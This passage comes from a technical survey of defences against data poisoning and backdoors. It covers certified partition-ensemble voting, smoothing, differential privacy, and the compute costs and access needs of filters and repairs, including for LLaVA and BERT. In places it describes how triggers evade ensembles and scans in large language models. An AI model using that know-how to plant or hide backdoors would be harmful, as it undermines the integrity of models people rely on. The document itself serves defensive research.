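1. Calculate a number, called a hash, from each training example, and use it to assign the example to one of *k* separate parts. For pictures, the hash is the sum of the pixel values, and its remainder after division by *k* gives the part.
2. Train one model on each part.
3. For each query, return the class that gets the most votes from the *k* models. In a tie, return the class that comes first in a fixed order.

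The hash must depend only on the example. If the owner assigned examples to parts in order of arrival, one extra example could move all the later ones to different parts and change every model. Training must also be repeatable, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples in each part and fix the random seed. Sharded training, which makes deletion faster, has the same basic structure.

The proof is short. Adding or deleting one example changes one part, so the other *k* − 1 models and their votes stay exactly the same. At worst, the affected model switches its vote from the leading class to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. After *r* insertions or deletions, a leader with n₁ votes still has at least n₁ − r, and a rival with n₂ votes has at most n₂ + r. The leader is therefore safe against any number of changes up to

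⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t)/2⌋

where *t* is 1 if the rival would win a tie and 0 if the leader would, and the brackets mean rounding down. The certificate is the smallest result over all rival classes.

Suppose 250 models cast 160 votes for one class, 60 for another and 30 for the rest. After 49 corrupted examples, the leader is still ahead by at least 111 to 109. After 50, the vote could be tied at 110. The certificate is 50 if the leader wins ties and 49 if it does not. These numbers count insertions and deletions. Altering an example counts as a deletion and an insertion, because the new version may belong to a different part, so the same vote certifies resistance to only 25 or 24 altered examples.

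The proof makes no assumptions about the poison or the type of model. It holds even if the attacker knows the hash and places every poisoned example in a different part. If the owner's data is already poisoned, a certificate of 50 means that any clean dataset within 50 insertions and deletions of it would have produced the same prediction.

Wang and Feizi (2023) point out in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* that the certificate also covers backdoors, provided that the trigger does not fool a model trained on clean data. The malware trigger in the EMBER tests did fool clean models, so a certificate would not have helped there.

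### The loss of accuracy

The leading class can have at most *k* votes, so no certificate can exceed *k*/2. More parts allow larger certificates, but each model then learns from less data. The last column of this table, from Levine and Feizi, shows how many insertions or deletions the ensemble could withstand while keeping a certified accuracy of 50%:

| Dataset | Parts | Accuracy of one model (%) | Clean accuracy of the vote (%) | Corrupted examples |
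|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1,200 | 77.0 | 95.9 | 448 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 3,000 | 49.5 | 93.4 | 509 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 73.9 | 89.2 | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 35.6 | 55.9 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4 | 70.2 | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2 | 55.7 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2 | 44.5 | none |

Ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers are more than 90% accurate, so the owner gives up over 20 points of accuracy for protection against nine poisoned pictures. Typical backdoor attacks on this dataset use 250 to 500 poisoned pictures. Someone who bought expired domains could have controlled 40,000 pictures in LAION-400M, and the owner would need at least 80,000 models to certify any prediction against that many.

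Splitting the data lowers accuracy more when there are many classes. On a 1,000-class version of ImageNet with small pictures, Wang and Feizi measured accuracies of 52.5% with one model, 35.9% with three parts and 18.3% with 16 parts, which can certify resistance to at most eight corrupted examples. Accuracy fell less, from 97.0% to 83.2% with 16 parts, when the true class only had to be among 100 guesses. Wang and Feizi suggest estimating the largest usable number of parts by dividing the size of the dataset by the number of examples one model needs to reach the desired accuracy. The owner can find how many examples a model needs by training single models on small fractions of the data.

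Small groups are likely to suffer most. If a group has 500 members in a dataset of 50,000, each of 250 models is trained on only about two of them. The models' predictions for the group may then differ even without an attack, and a narrow vote gives a small certificate. Average certified accuracy can hide this, just as average clean accuracy can.

Scarce labels cause a similar problem. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) applies partitioning to networks of linked items where few items have labels. With 100 parts, clean accuracy on one dataset dropped to just over 20%. Letting the models supply some of the missing labels generally restored it to 70–80%. But when the attacker could corrupt both labels and links, the ensemble had almost no certified accuracy against even one change.

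An ensemble often withstands more poison than its certificate guarantees, because changing one model's vote usually takes several poisoned examples. Wang and Feizi planted a single-pixel backdoor with 1,281 poisoned pictures. It succeeded 67.4% of the time against one model and 0.35% of the time against an ensemble trained on 16 parts of the data. But the owner can't count on this extra resistance. When the trigger was a larger patch, the same number of poisoned pictures succeeded 99.5% of the time against one model and 99.0% against the ensemble.

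### Getting more from the same vote

Later methods keep the partition and improve the certificates. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) reuses each example in several models with overlapping training sets. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) adds a second round of voting, in which every model chooses between the top two classes.

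In the earlier example, 30 models voted for neither of the top two classes. If 20 of them prefer the leader to the runner-up, the leader wins the run-off 180 to 70, and closing the gap takes 55 corrupted examples instead of 50. The attacker can also try to change which classes reach the run-off, so the certificate has to be the smallest number of corrupted examples that any of these attacks would need.

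The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent, against different numbers of insertions or deletions:

| Method | Models | Data per model | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite Aggregation | 800 | 2% | 48.9 | 19.9 | – | – |
| Run-off, 16 models per part | 800 | 2% | 52.7 | 27.5 | – | – |
| Run-off, 32 models per part | 1,600 | 2% | 61.5 | 47.6 | – | – |
| Finite Aggregation with run-off | 4,000 | 0.4% | 48.3 | 40.7 | 26.4 | 14.6 |

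The third row needs some caution because doubling the number of models per part raised certified accuracy against 20 examples by 20 points, but by only 0.4 points on traffic signs.

If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* is true, partition ensembles that use the most data-efficient models are already within a constant factor of the best possible defence. Further large gains would then have to come from models that need fewer examples rather than from better voting schemes.

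*Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) adapts a pretrained model that links pictures with text, using only a few labelled examples per class. The method's certified accuracy on CIFAR-FS, a set of small photographs, was 96% against three poisoned examples. The certificate covers only the examples used for the adaptation, so the owner still has to trust the pretrained model.

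### When the attacker can change only labels

The proof can cover many more changes if the owner can trust the inputs and doubts only the labels. All the models can then share a feature extractor trained on every picture without labels, and each model uses only the labels in its own part of the data. In Levine and Feizi's tests on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 parts, this raised clean accuracy from 44.5% to 89.0%, and certified accuracy was at least 50% against 392 changed labels. The proof no longer applies if the attacker can also alter pictures, because one altered picture may affect the shared extractor and through it every vote.

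The vote-counting proof assumes that a single changed label can reverse a model's vote. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, calculate how many changes it really takes. For a very wide network with strong regularisation and two classes, the prediction is the sign of

Σ yᵢQᵢ

where yᵢ is the label of training example *i*, written as +1 or −1, and Qᵢ is the similarity between that example and the query, as the network measures it. Changing a label reverses the sign of its term, so the best attack starts with the largest terms that support the prediction. Suppose the sum is 5.0 and the largest terms are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8. Changing those labels reduces the sum to 3.0, then 1.2, then −0.4. The prediction withstands two changes and fails at the third.

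With this extra information, an ensemble of just 10 models certified a median of 219 changed labels on CIFAR-10, compared with 173 for 1,000 models of the same kind. Both are below Levine and Feizi's 392, which they obtained with different models. A single wide network trained on all the data kept some certified accuracy up to 1,000 changed labels, or 2% of the dataset, whereas an ordinary vote of 1,000 models cannot certify more than 500. These certificates are exact only for infinitely wide networks. For real networks, they are approximations that improve with width.

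### Smoothing over the training data

Randomised smoothing can give a certificate against poisoning if the owner adds noise to the training data, not only to the query. To defend against attacks on labels, the owner makes many copies of the dataset, changes each label in each copy with probability *q*, trains a model on each copy and takes a vote of their predictions.

An attacker who changes one label in the original data makes any particular noisy copy at most (1 − q)/q times as likely as before. If the losing class in a two-class task wins a share *p* of the votes, then *r* changed labels can raise that share to at most

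p · ((1 − q)/q)ʳ

The prediction is safe as long as this share is below ½. With *q* = 0.4 and *p* = 0.001, each changed label multiplies the share by at most 1.5, so the prediction withstands 15 changes. More noise brings the multiplier closer to 1 but makes the labels harder to learn from.

Training thousands of models would take far too long, so Rosenfeld uses a linear classifier on fixed features. Its prediction depends on a weighted sum of the labels, so a formula can bound the result of the vote. For telling handwritten 1s from 7s, certified accuracy was 75% with 4% of the labels changed, a level at which an undefended network did worse than random guessing. The method does less well on harder tasks, and Levine and Feizi report that its clean accuracy on all ten digits is below 60%.

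Other kinds of noise protect against other attacks. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) describes a method that trains each model on a small random sample of the data, with noise added to the pictures and, if needed, to the labels. Noise added to the picture being classified masks the backdoor trigger. Sampling helps because many samples contain no poisoned examples. If 1% of the data is poisoned, about 37% of samples of 100 examples contain none.

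On the 1s and 7s, this method kept a certified accuracy of over 45% with 2% of the data poisoned by a clean-label backdoor. An earlier method without sampling certified nothing useful beyond 0.5%. But the certificate applies only if the attacker makes very small changes to the poisoned pictures and the query. The limit allows one pixel to go from black to white. The method also needed 10,000 models to estimate the votes, and each certificate has a small chance of being wrong.

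### Differentially private training

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can affect the result of a calculation, so it also limits what a poisoned example can do. The usual training method, DP-SGD, caps the length of each example's gradient and adds random noise at every step. In its simplest form, differential privacy guarantees that adding or removing one example changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε.

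This gives the same bound as label smoothing, with e^ε in place of (1 − q)/q. If 5% of training runs produce the losing class in a two-class task, then *R* insertions or deletions can raise that share to at most 0.05 · e^(Rε). The prediction therefore withstands 23 changes with ε = 0.1, but only two with ε = 1. The guarantee is about probabilities over training runs, so the owner has to train many models and take a vote. The noise also lowers the models' accuracy.

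*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) gets larger certificates by tracking the privacy loss more precisely, and adds noise to the query so that the certificates also cover triggers. It also corrects an earlier analysis by Liu and colleagues, which ignored part of the combined effect of several changes and so could overstate the guaranteed resistance.

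The same theory covers partition ensembles. If the owner picks one of 250 models at random, the chance that *R* corrupted examples have affected it is at most *R*/250. In the worked example, the leader's share of 0.64 can therefore fall, and the runner-up's share of 0.24 can rise, by at most *R*/250 each. The two shares could meet at *R* = 50, as in the direct proof.

### Why a finished model cannot get a certificate

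A certificate cannot be worked out from the finished weights alone, because it depends on the models that training would have produced from other datasets. Two training procedures can produce identical weights and still need completely different certificates. If one procedure always returns the same weights whatever the data, no amount of poison can change its predictions. If the other is ordinary training, a single poisoned example may be enough to change them.

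An owner who kept the training data, the starting weights and the order of the examples could in principle analyse the old training run. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) gives limits on every weight after each training step that hold for all permitted changes to the data. These limits widen during training, and Mohgaonkar and colleagues report that the limits can become useless within a few steps, especially with more than two classes. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by encoding the whole run as one optimisation problem, but achieves exact certification only for small linear models.

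Even a perfect analysis might show that a model is vulnerable to poisoning, because ordinary training has no built-in limit on the influence of one example. Peinemann and colleagues demonstrate this with a backdoor that takes only one poisoned example to plant.

A data filter alone does not provide a certificate, because its detection rate describes only known attacks. Many filters also compare each example with the rest of the dataset, so one added example can change which clean examples the filter discards.

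An owner can combine a filter with a partition ensemble by filtering each part separately. The proof still holds because the filter is then a step in training that part's model. Filtering the whole dataset before the split can break the proof, because one poisoned example may then affect several parts. This is safe, however, if the filter scores each example by a rule that is fixed in advance and does not depend on the other suspect examples.

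Guarantees for a finished model are different. The multiaccuracy loop limits only how much each listed group's average prediction changes, so any one member's prediction can still change. The self-correction methods of Goldwasser and colleagues keep answers close to those of a canonical model however many examples the attacker corrupted, provided that the model being corrected is accurate enough on average and the true labels follow a suitable pattern. A partition certificate needs neither condition and applies to a single prediction, but it gives no protection once the attacker corrupts more examples than the certified limit.

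## What each defence costs and what access it needs

Only about 5% of the 183 papers that Abad and colleagues reviewed report how long a defence takes to run, and hardware, datasets and models differ between papers. An owner can still compare defences roughly by counting how many times each one has to run the model.

### Counting model evaluations

A forward pass calculates the model's prediction for one input. Training also needs a backward pass, which calculates how to change the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass because it calculates gradients for both the activations and the weights. Training on one example therefore takes about as much computation as three forward passes.

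Suppose the owner trained a classifier on 50,000 examples for 100 epochs, or complete passes through the data. That is 5 million example passes, so

cost of one training run = 3 × 5 million = 15 million forward passes

Fine-tuning the model on 2,500 clean examples for 20 epochs takes 50,000 example passes, or 1% of a full training run. The table gives the same calculation for the other defences. The last column shows how many predictions the service can make before the extra model calls have used as much compute as a full training run.

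| Defence | One-off cost, in training runs | Model calls per prediction | Predictions until extra calls cost one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group correction, 5,000 audit examples | 0.0003 | 1 | – |
| Fine-tuning on 2,500 clean examples | 0.01 | 1 | – |
| Adversarial repair, five search steps per update | 0.06 | 1 | – |
| Dampening, one gradient per training example | 0.01 | 1 | – |
| Filtering and retraining, features from the deployed model | 1.003 | 1 | – |
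| Filtering and retraining, features from a new model | 2.003 | 1 | – |
| Partition ensemble, 250 parts | 1 | 250 | 60,000 |
| Run-off election, 800 models with 2% of the data each | 16 | 800 | 19,000 |
| Query-time wrapper, 100 extra calls | 0 | 101 | 150,000 |
| Self-correction of a linear score, 6,400 queries | 0 | 6,400 | 2,300 |

Group correction is almost free because it needs only one forward pass per audit example and no gradients.

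Scoring the training data for a filter takes one forward pass per example, so nearly all the compute goes to retraining. An owner who cannot take features from the deployed model has to train another model first, which doubles the compute. A filter that trims the data and retrains in several rounds needs one training run per round.

A partition ensemble takes no more compute to train than a single model, because each of its 250 models learns from only 200 examples. However, every prediction then takes 250 forward passes. On a service with a million queries a day, a wrapper that makes 100 extra calls per query would take less than four hours to use as much compute as a training run. The calls can run in parallel, so users need not wait 100 times as long.

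The compute needed for fine-tuning depends heavily on the number of epochs, which varies widely between published tests. *Augmented Neural Fine-Tuning for Efficient Backdoor Purification* (2024) used 125 epochs of fine-tuning in one set of experiments, 25 in another and three on ImageNet. Its tests of the pruning method ANP ran for 500 epochs in one case and 30 in another. *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data* (2022) gave every repair method 100 epochs. With 2,500 examples, 100 epochs take 5% of the compute of a training run and 500 take 25%. Both are well below the compute needed for retraining. Pawelczyk and colleagues capped their unlearning tests at 10%.

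Choosing the settings for a repair can take more compute than the repair itself. Lukas and Kerschbaum suggest that the owner plant a known backdoor in the model, try many combinations of settings, and keep the one that removes it best. If each trial takes 1% of the compute of a training run, trying 50 combinations takes half a run, plus the compute needed to plant the backdoor.

### Measured times for filters and scans

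Zeng and colleagues, who developed Meta-Sift, timed several ways of scoring the CIFAR-10 training data against the time needed to train a classifier. The training time is for one RTX 2080 Ti, an older desktop graphics card:

| Step | Seconds | Share of training time (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Training the classifier | 5,411 | 100 |
| Distance from the average picture of each class | 10 | 0.2 |
| Spectral scores, given a trained model | 15 | 0.3 |
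| Loss after a few epochs | 210 | 4 |
| Meta-Sift, five rounds of 100 seconds | 500 | 9 |
| Influence of each example on its own loss, given a trained model | 19,832 | 367 |

The running-time model fits the simpler methods fairly well. Zeng and colleagues list 200 epochs for this classifier, so spectral scoring, which needs one forward pass per example, should take about 9 seconds in total, and they measured 15. The loss scan needs five epochs of training, which should take 135 seconds, and it took 210. The model does not fit influence scores, which took nearly four times as long as training. The researchers dropped them on subsets of ImageNet because they required too much computation.

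On this hardware, spectral filtering and retraining would take about an hour and a half if the deployed model supplies the features, and three hours if not. *SAGE* uses its own feature extractor, which took about 30 minutes to train on an RTX A5000, a workstation card. Filtering 50,000 pictures took another four minutes. The owner can reuse the extractor, so each later dataset of that size takes only four minutes.

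Some filters need much more computation per example. *RPP* (2026) describes one with a guarantee that holds under stated assumptions. On an A100, training its preliminary model on CIFAR-10 took under 10 minutes, and checking each image took 0.0162 seconds. At that rate, checking all 50,000 training images would take 13.5 minutes, longer than training. On an RTX 4090, a desktop card, checking them would take 23 minutes.

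Scanning the finished model can take seconds or days, depending on the method. Reese and colleagues describe weight analysis, which looks for statistical anomalies in the weights, as fast because it does not run the model on any inputs. They describe trigger inversion, which reconstructs a trigger from the model, as more powerful but computationally intensive. Trigger inversion usually tests each class in turn as the possible target. If the search for one class takes ten passes over 2,500 clean examples, scanning ten classes takes about 5% as much computation as the training run in the cost model, and scanning 200 classes takes as much as the whole run.

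Scans that learn from other models can take even more compute. Zeng and colleagues tested MNTD, which learns to recognise poisoned models from 256 clean and 256 poisoned ones. Training those 512 models on 1,000 examples each, for 100 epochs, would take about as much compute as ten full training runs. This makes more sense for a laboratory that inspects many similar models than for the owner of one.

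### Measured times for repairs

Two papers report repair times for models larger than the usual image classifiers. *GARD* (2026) compares methods for models that link images with text, and *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) covers LLaVA-1.5, a model with 7 billion parameters that answers questions about images.

| Model and hardware | Repair | Clean examples | Time |
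|---|---|---|---|
| Picture–text model, one RTX 4090 | CleanCLIP | 500,000 | 215 minutes |
| | PAR | 500,000 | 148 minutes |
| | InverTune | 50,000 | 93 minutes |
| | GARD | 20,000 | 43 minutes |
| LLaVA-1.5, two RTX 3090s | ANP | 500 | 156 minutes |
| | Fine-Pruning | 1,000 | 29 minutes |
| | Fine-tuning | 1,000 | 25 minutes |
| LLaVA-1.5, one RTX 3090 | OrthoPurify | 64 | 46 seconds |

CleanCLIP and GARD both trained for ten epochs, so comparing their times shows how much an adversarial search slows training. GARD used one twenty-fifth as many examples but took one-fifth as long, so each example took about five times as long. This is close to the factor of six in the cost model. InverTune reconstructs the trigger, but about 80% of its time went on an earlier step, the search for single changes that mislead the model on many inputs.

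Repairs that take longer don't always work better. On LLaVA, a patch backdoor still worked 74% of the time after two and a half hours of ANP, and 98% of the time after fine-tuning. OrthoPurify, which combines a short fine-tuning with a few matrix calculations, removed it in under a minute. Fine-Pruning also removed this backdoor but did not work as well against other attacks or on other models.

For BERT, a much smaller language model, *Patronus* (2025) reports five and a half minutes per epoch and 15 gigabytes of memory on H800 processors.

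Tests by Abad and colleagues suggest that computing time can far exceed such figures. Their 2,798 successful experiments took more than 170 days of computing, an average of about an hour and a half each. Three of the defences did not finish within ten hours in some settings. Several others took longer on clean models than on backdoored ones, perhaps because they kept searching for a backdoor that was not there. An owner who runs a defence as a precaution may therefore need to allow more time than was measured on a poisoned model.

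### The cost of people and delay

Defences that rely on clean examples vary widely in how many they need. *SAGE*, whose defence needs only 22 verified pictures, lists others that use 100 or 1,000 clean examples. Another, De-Pois, uses 20% of the training data, or 10,000 pictures. When De-Pois had only 0.5% of the training data, its accuracy fell from about 0.9 to 0.7.

Checking examples by hand does not always catch poison. The annotators tested by Zeng and colleagues caught 92% of flipped labels and 89% of examples with both a changed picture and a wrong label, but missed most clean-label poison. If an owner draws 1,000 examples from a dataset in which 1% are clean-label poison, about ten will be poisoned, and the annotators will miss about nine of them. In the same study, eight poisoned examples were enough to ruin the repair method I-BAU.

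Human review of flagged examples has the same weakness. Spectral filtering can flag 3,750 pictures to remove 250 poisoned ones. The annotators wrongly rejected 9% of clean pictures, so a review with their error rates would recover about 3,200 of the 3,500 clean ones. It would also return about 27 poisoned pictures to the dataset if they were mislabelled, or about 215 if they were correctly labelled. Returning 27 may be harmless, since one spectral-filtering test left 57 poisoned pictures in the data and still stopped the backdoor. Returning 215 would put back most of the poisoned pictures the filter had removed. Reviewing all 3,750 is therefore worthwhile only if the owner needs the clean pictures back and expects the poisoned ones to be mislabelled.

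After any change to the weights, the owner has to test the model again, class by class. If a class has *n* test examples and the true accuracy is *p*, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

If a classifier is 90% accurate on a class, measuring that accuracy with a standard error of one percentage point takes 900 labelled examples. Ten classes need 9,000, more than three times the clean set used for the repair. Labelling accounts for most of the expense, because running the model on the examples costs almost nothing. An owner who still has a trusted test set of that size has already paid for the labels. Both repaired and retrained models need this test, but a retrained model starts from new random weights, so it may also change its answers on inputs that the old model handled well.

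The time a fix takes also matters, because the poisoned model may have to stay in service until it is ready. Lukas and Kerschbaum estimate that training takes around 100 GPU hours for ResNet-18 on ImageNet and more than 10,000 for CLIP. With eight GPUs, that is about half a day for ResNet-18 and more than 52 days for CLIP. A service that receives 100 triggered queries a day would receive over 5,000 while CLIP was being retrained. Lukas and Kerschbaum's repair took five hours on one A100. A wrapper can reduce the exposure in the meantime, and its overhead matters less if it is only temporary.

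### What access each defence needs

A defence can be well within the owner's budget but unusable because the owner lacks the access it needs. In the table, "queries" means that the defender only needs to send inputs and receive predictions.

| Defence | Access to the model | Original training data | Clean examples | Identified poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group correction | Queries | Can replace clean examples | Labelled | No |
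| Blending test (STRIP) | Queries, with probabilities | No | Unlabelled | No |
| Purification of inputs | Queries | No | No | No |
| Self-correction | Queries | No | Labelled, to check accuracy | No |
| Weight analysis | Weights | No | No | No |
| Trigger reconstruction | Weights | No | Yes | No |
| Pruning with CLP | Weights | No | No | No |
| Fine-tuning, adversarial repair | Weights | No | Labelled | No |
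| Unlearning | Weights | Usually | No | Yes |
| Subtracting the corruption | Weights | No | New pictures | Known trigger or type of error |
| Spectral filtering and retraining | Weights, or an extra training run | Yes | No | No |
| SAGE and retraining | None | Yes | 20 for CIFAR-10 | Two examples |
| Partition ensemble | None | Yes | No | No |

Some defences have requirements that these columns don't cover. For example, group correction needs group membership information, many purifiers need a trusted generative model, and self-correction needs suitably patterned labels. Weight analysis works best with a set of reference models.

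The most common obstacle to repair is the need for clean data from the model's own task. *Plato's Form* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares 15 repair methods for language models. Ten need such data, and two others require knowledge of what kind of output the backdoor produces. *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data* eases the data requirement by working without labels.

Chen and colleagues instead propose sending the model to a repair service. The service trains pairs of models, one clean and one backdoored, from the same base model, and compares their weights to find what many backdoors have in common. It then weakens matching changes in the customer's model. The service trains the pairs only once and can reuse them. The customer has to hand over the model's weights but doesn't need to supply clean data.

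### The bill for three owners

An owner who has the weights and all 50,000 training examples can use any defence in the table if they also have the clean examples or identified poison it needs. For a classifier of the size that Zeng and colleagues timed, retraining takes an hour and a half on an old graphics card, so a repair that is 99% faster saves little time. Repair may even take more work overall, because fine-tuning needs 2,500 trusted labels that spectral filtering doesn't. The main work for this owner is validating the new model and dealing with the flagged data.

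Someone who bought the model has its weights but not its training data, so they can't use filters, sharding or most unlearning methods unless the vendor cooperates. Training a replacement would require a new dataset of 50,000 labelled examples, compared with 2,500 for a repair. Both options also need 9,000 labels for validation, which brings the totals to about 59,000 and 11,500. That is a ratio of about five to one, compared with 100 to one for computation. A buyer who already has a trusted test set doesn't need the validation labels, so the ratio of labels rises to 20 to one.

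A customer with only an interface to the model can audit its outputs, correct them by group, or filter the queries. Group correction needs one call per query. If the provider charges by the call, a wrapper that makes 100 extra calls per query multiplies the bill by 101. A purifier runs on the customer's own hardware instead. At the half second per picture that Yu and colleagues measured for SemPurify, purifying a million pictures a day would occupy six A100s full time. That is about 142 GPU hours a day, more than the roughly 100 needed to train ResNet-18 on ImageNet. The customer can reduce this computation by purifying only the inputs where a wrong answer would do serious harm. The provider may replace the model at any time, and the customer then has to repeat the audit.

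### How the balance shifts with size

The comparison between a wrapper and retraining does not depend on the size of the model, because a larger model makes every forward pass more expensive on both sides. With *N* training examples, *E* epochs and *q* extra calls per query, the costs are equal after

3NE/q predictions

For ImageNet's 1.28 million pictures, with 100 epochs and 100 extra calls per prediction, a wrapper's extra compute equals that of retraining after 3.8 million predictions instead of 150,000. More training data therefore lowers a wrapper's compute relative to retraining, while more weights leave the comparison unchanged. More weights also make an ensemble harder to store, since 250 copies of a 7-billion-weight model contain 1.75 trillion weights.

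As models and datasets grow, repair takes a much smaller fraction of the time needed for retraining. Lukas and Kerschbaum needed up to an hour to repair ResNet-18 on ImageNet, about 1% of the time needed to train it from scratch. For CLIP, five hours of repair is less than 0.05% of the training time. But repair also became harder. It needed 500 clean images for CIFAR-10 and about 30,000 for ImageNet, and fully repairing CLIP with a clean set of 1% lowered its accuracy by up to eight points.

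Many defences run out of time or memory at larger scales. When Abad and colleagues tested defences on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, runs often exceeded limits of 10 or 24 hours, and some failed after using more than 300 gigabytes of memory. Meta-Sift was the only defence they tested that stopped the attacks on ImageNet while keeping accuracy high. It needs the training data, which a buyer of a large model is unlikely to have.

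Detection also gets harder as models grow. Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis, the scan that needs the least computation, becomes much less effective on large, complex models. Trigger inversion lost less effectiveness as models grew, but they consider traditional detection computationally infeasible for large language models, because there are too many possible text inputs and a trigger can be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation.
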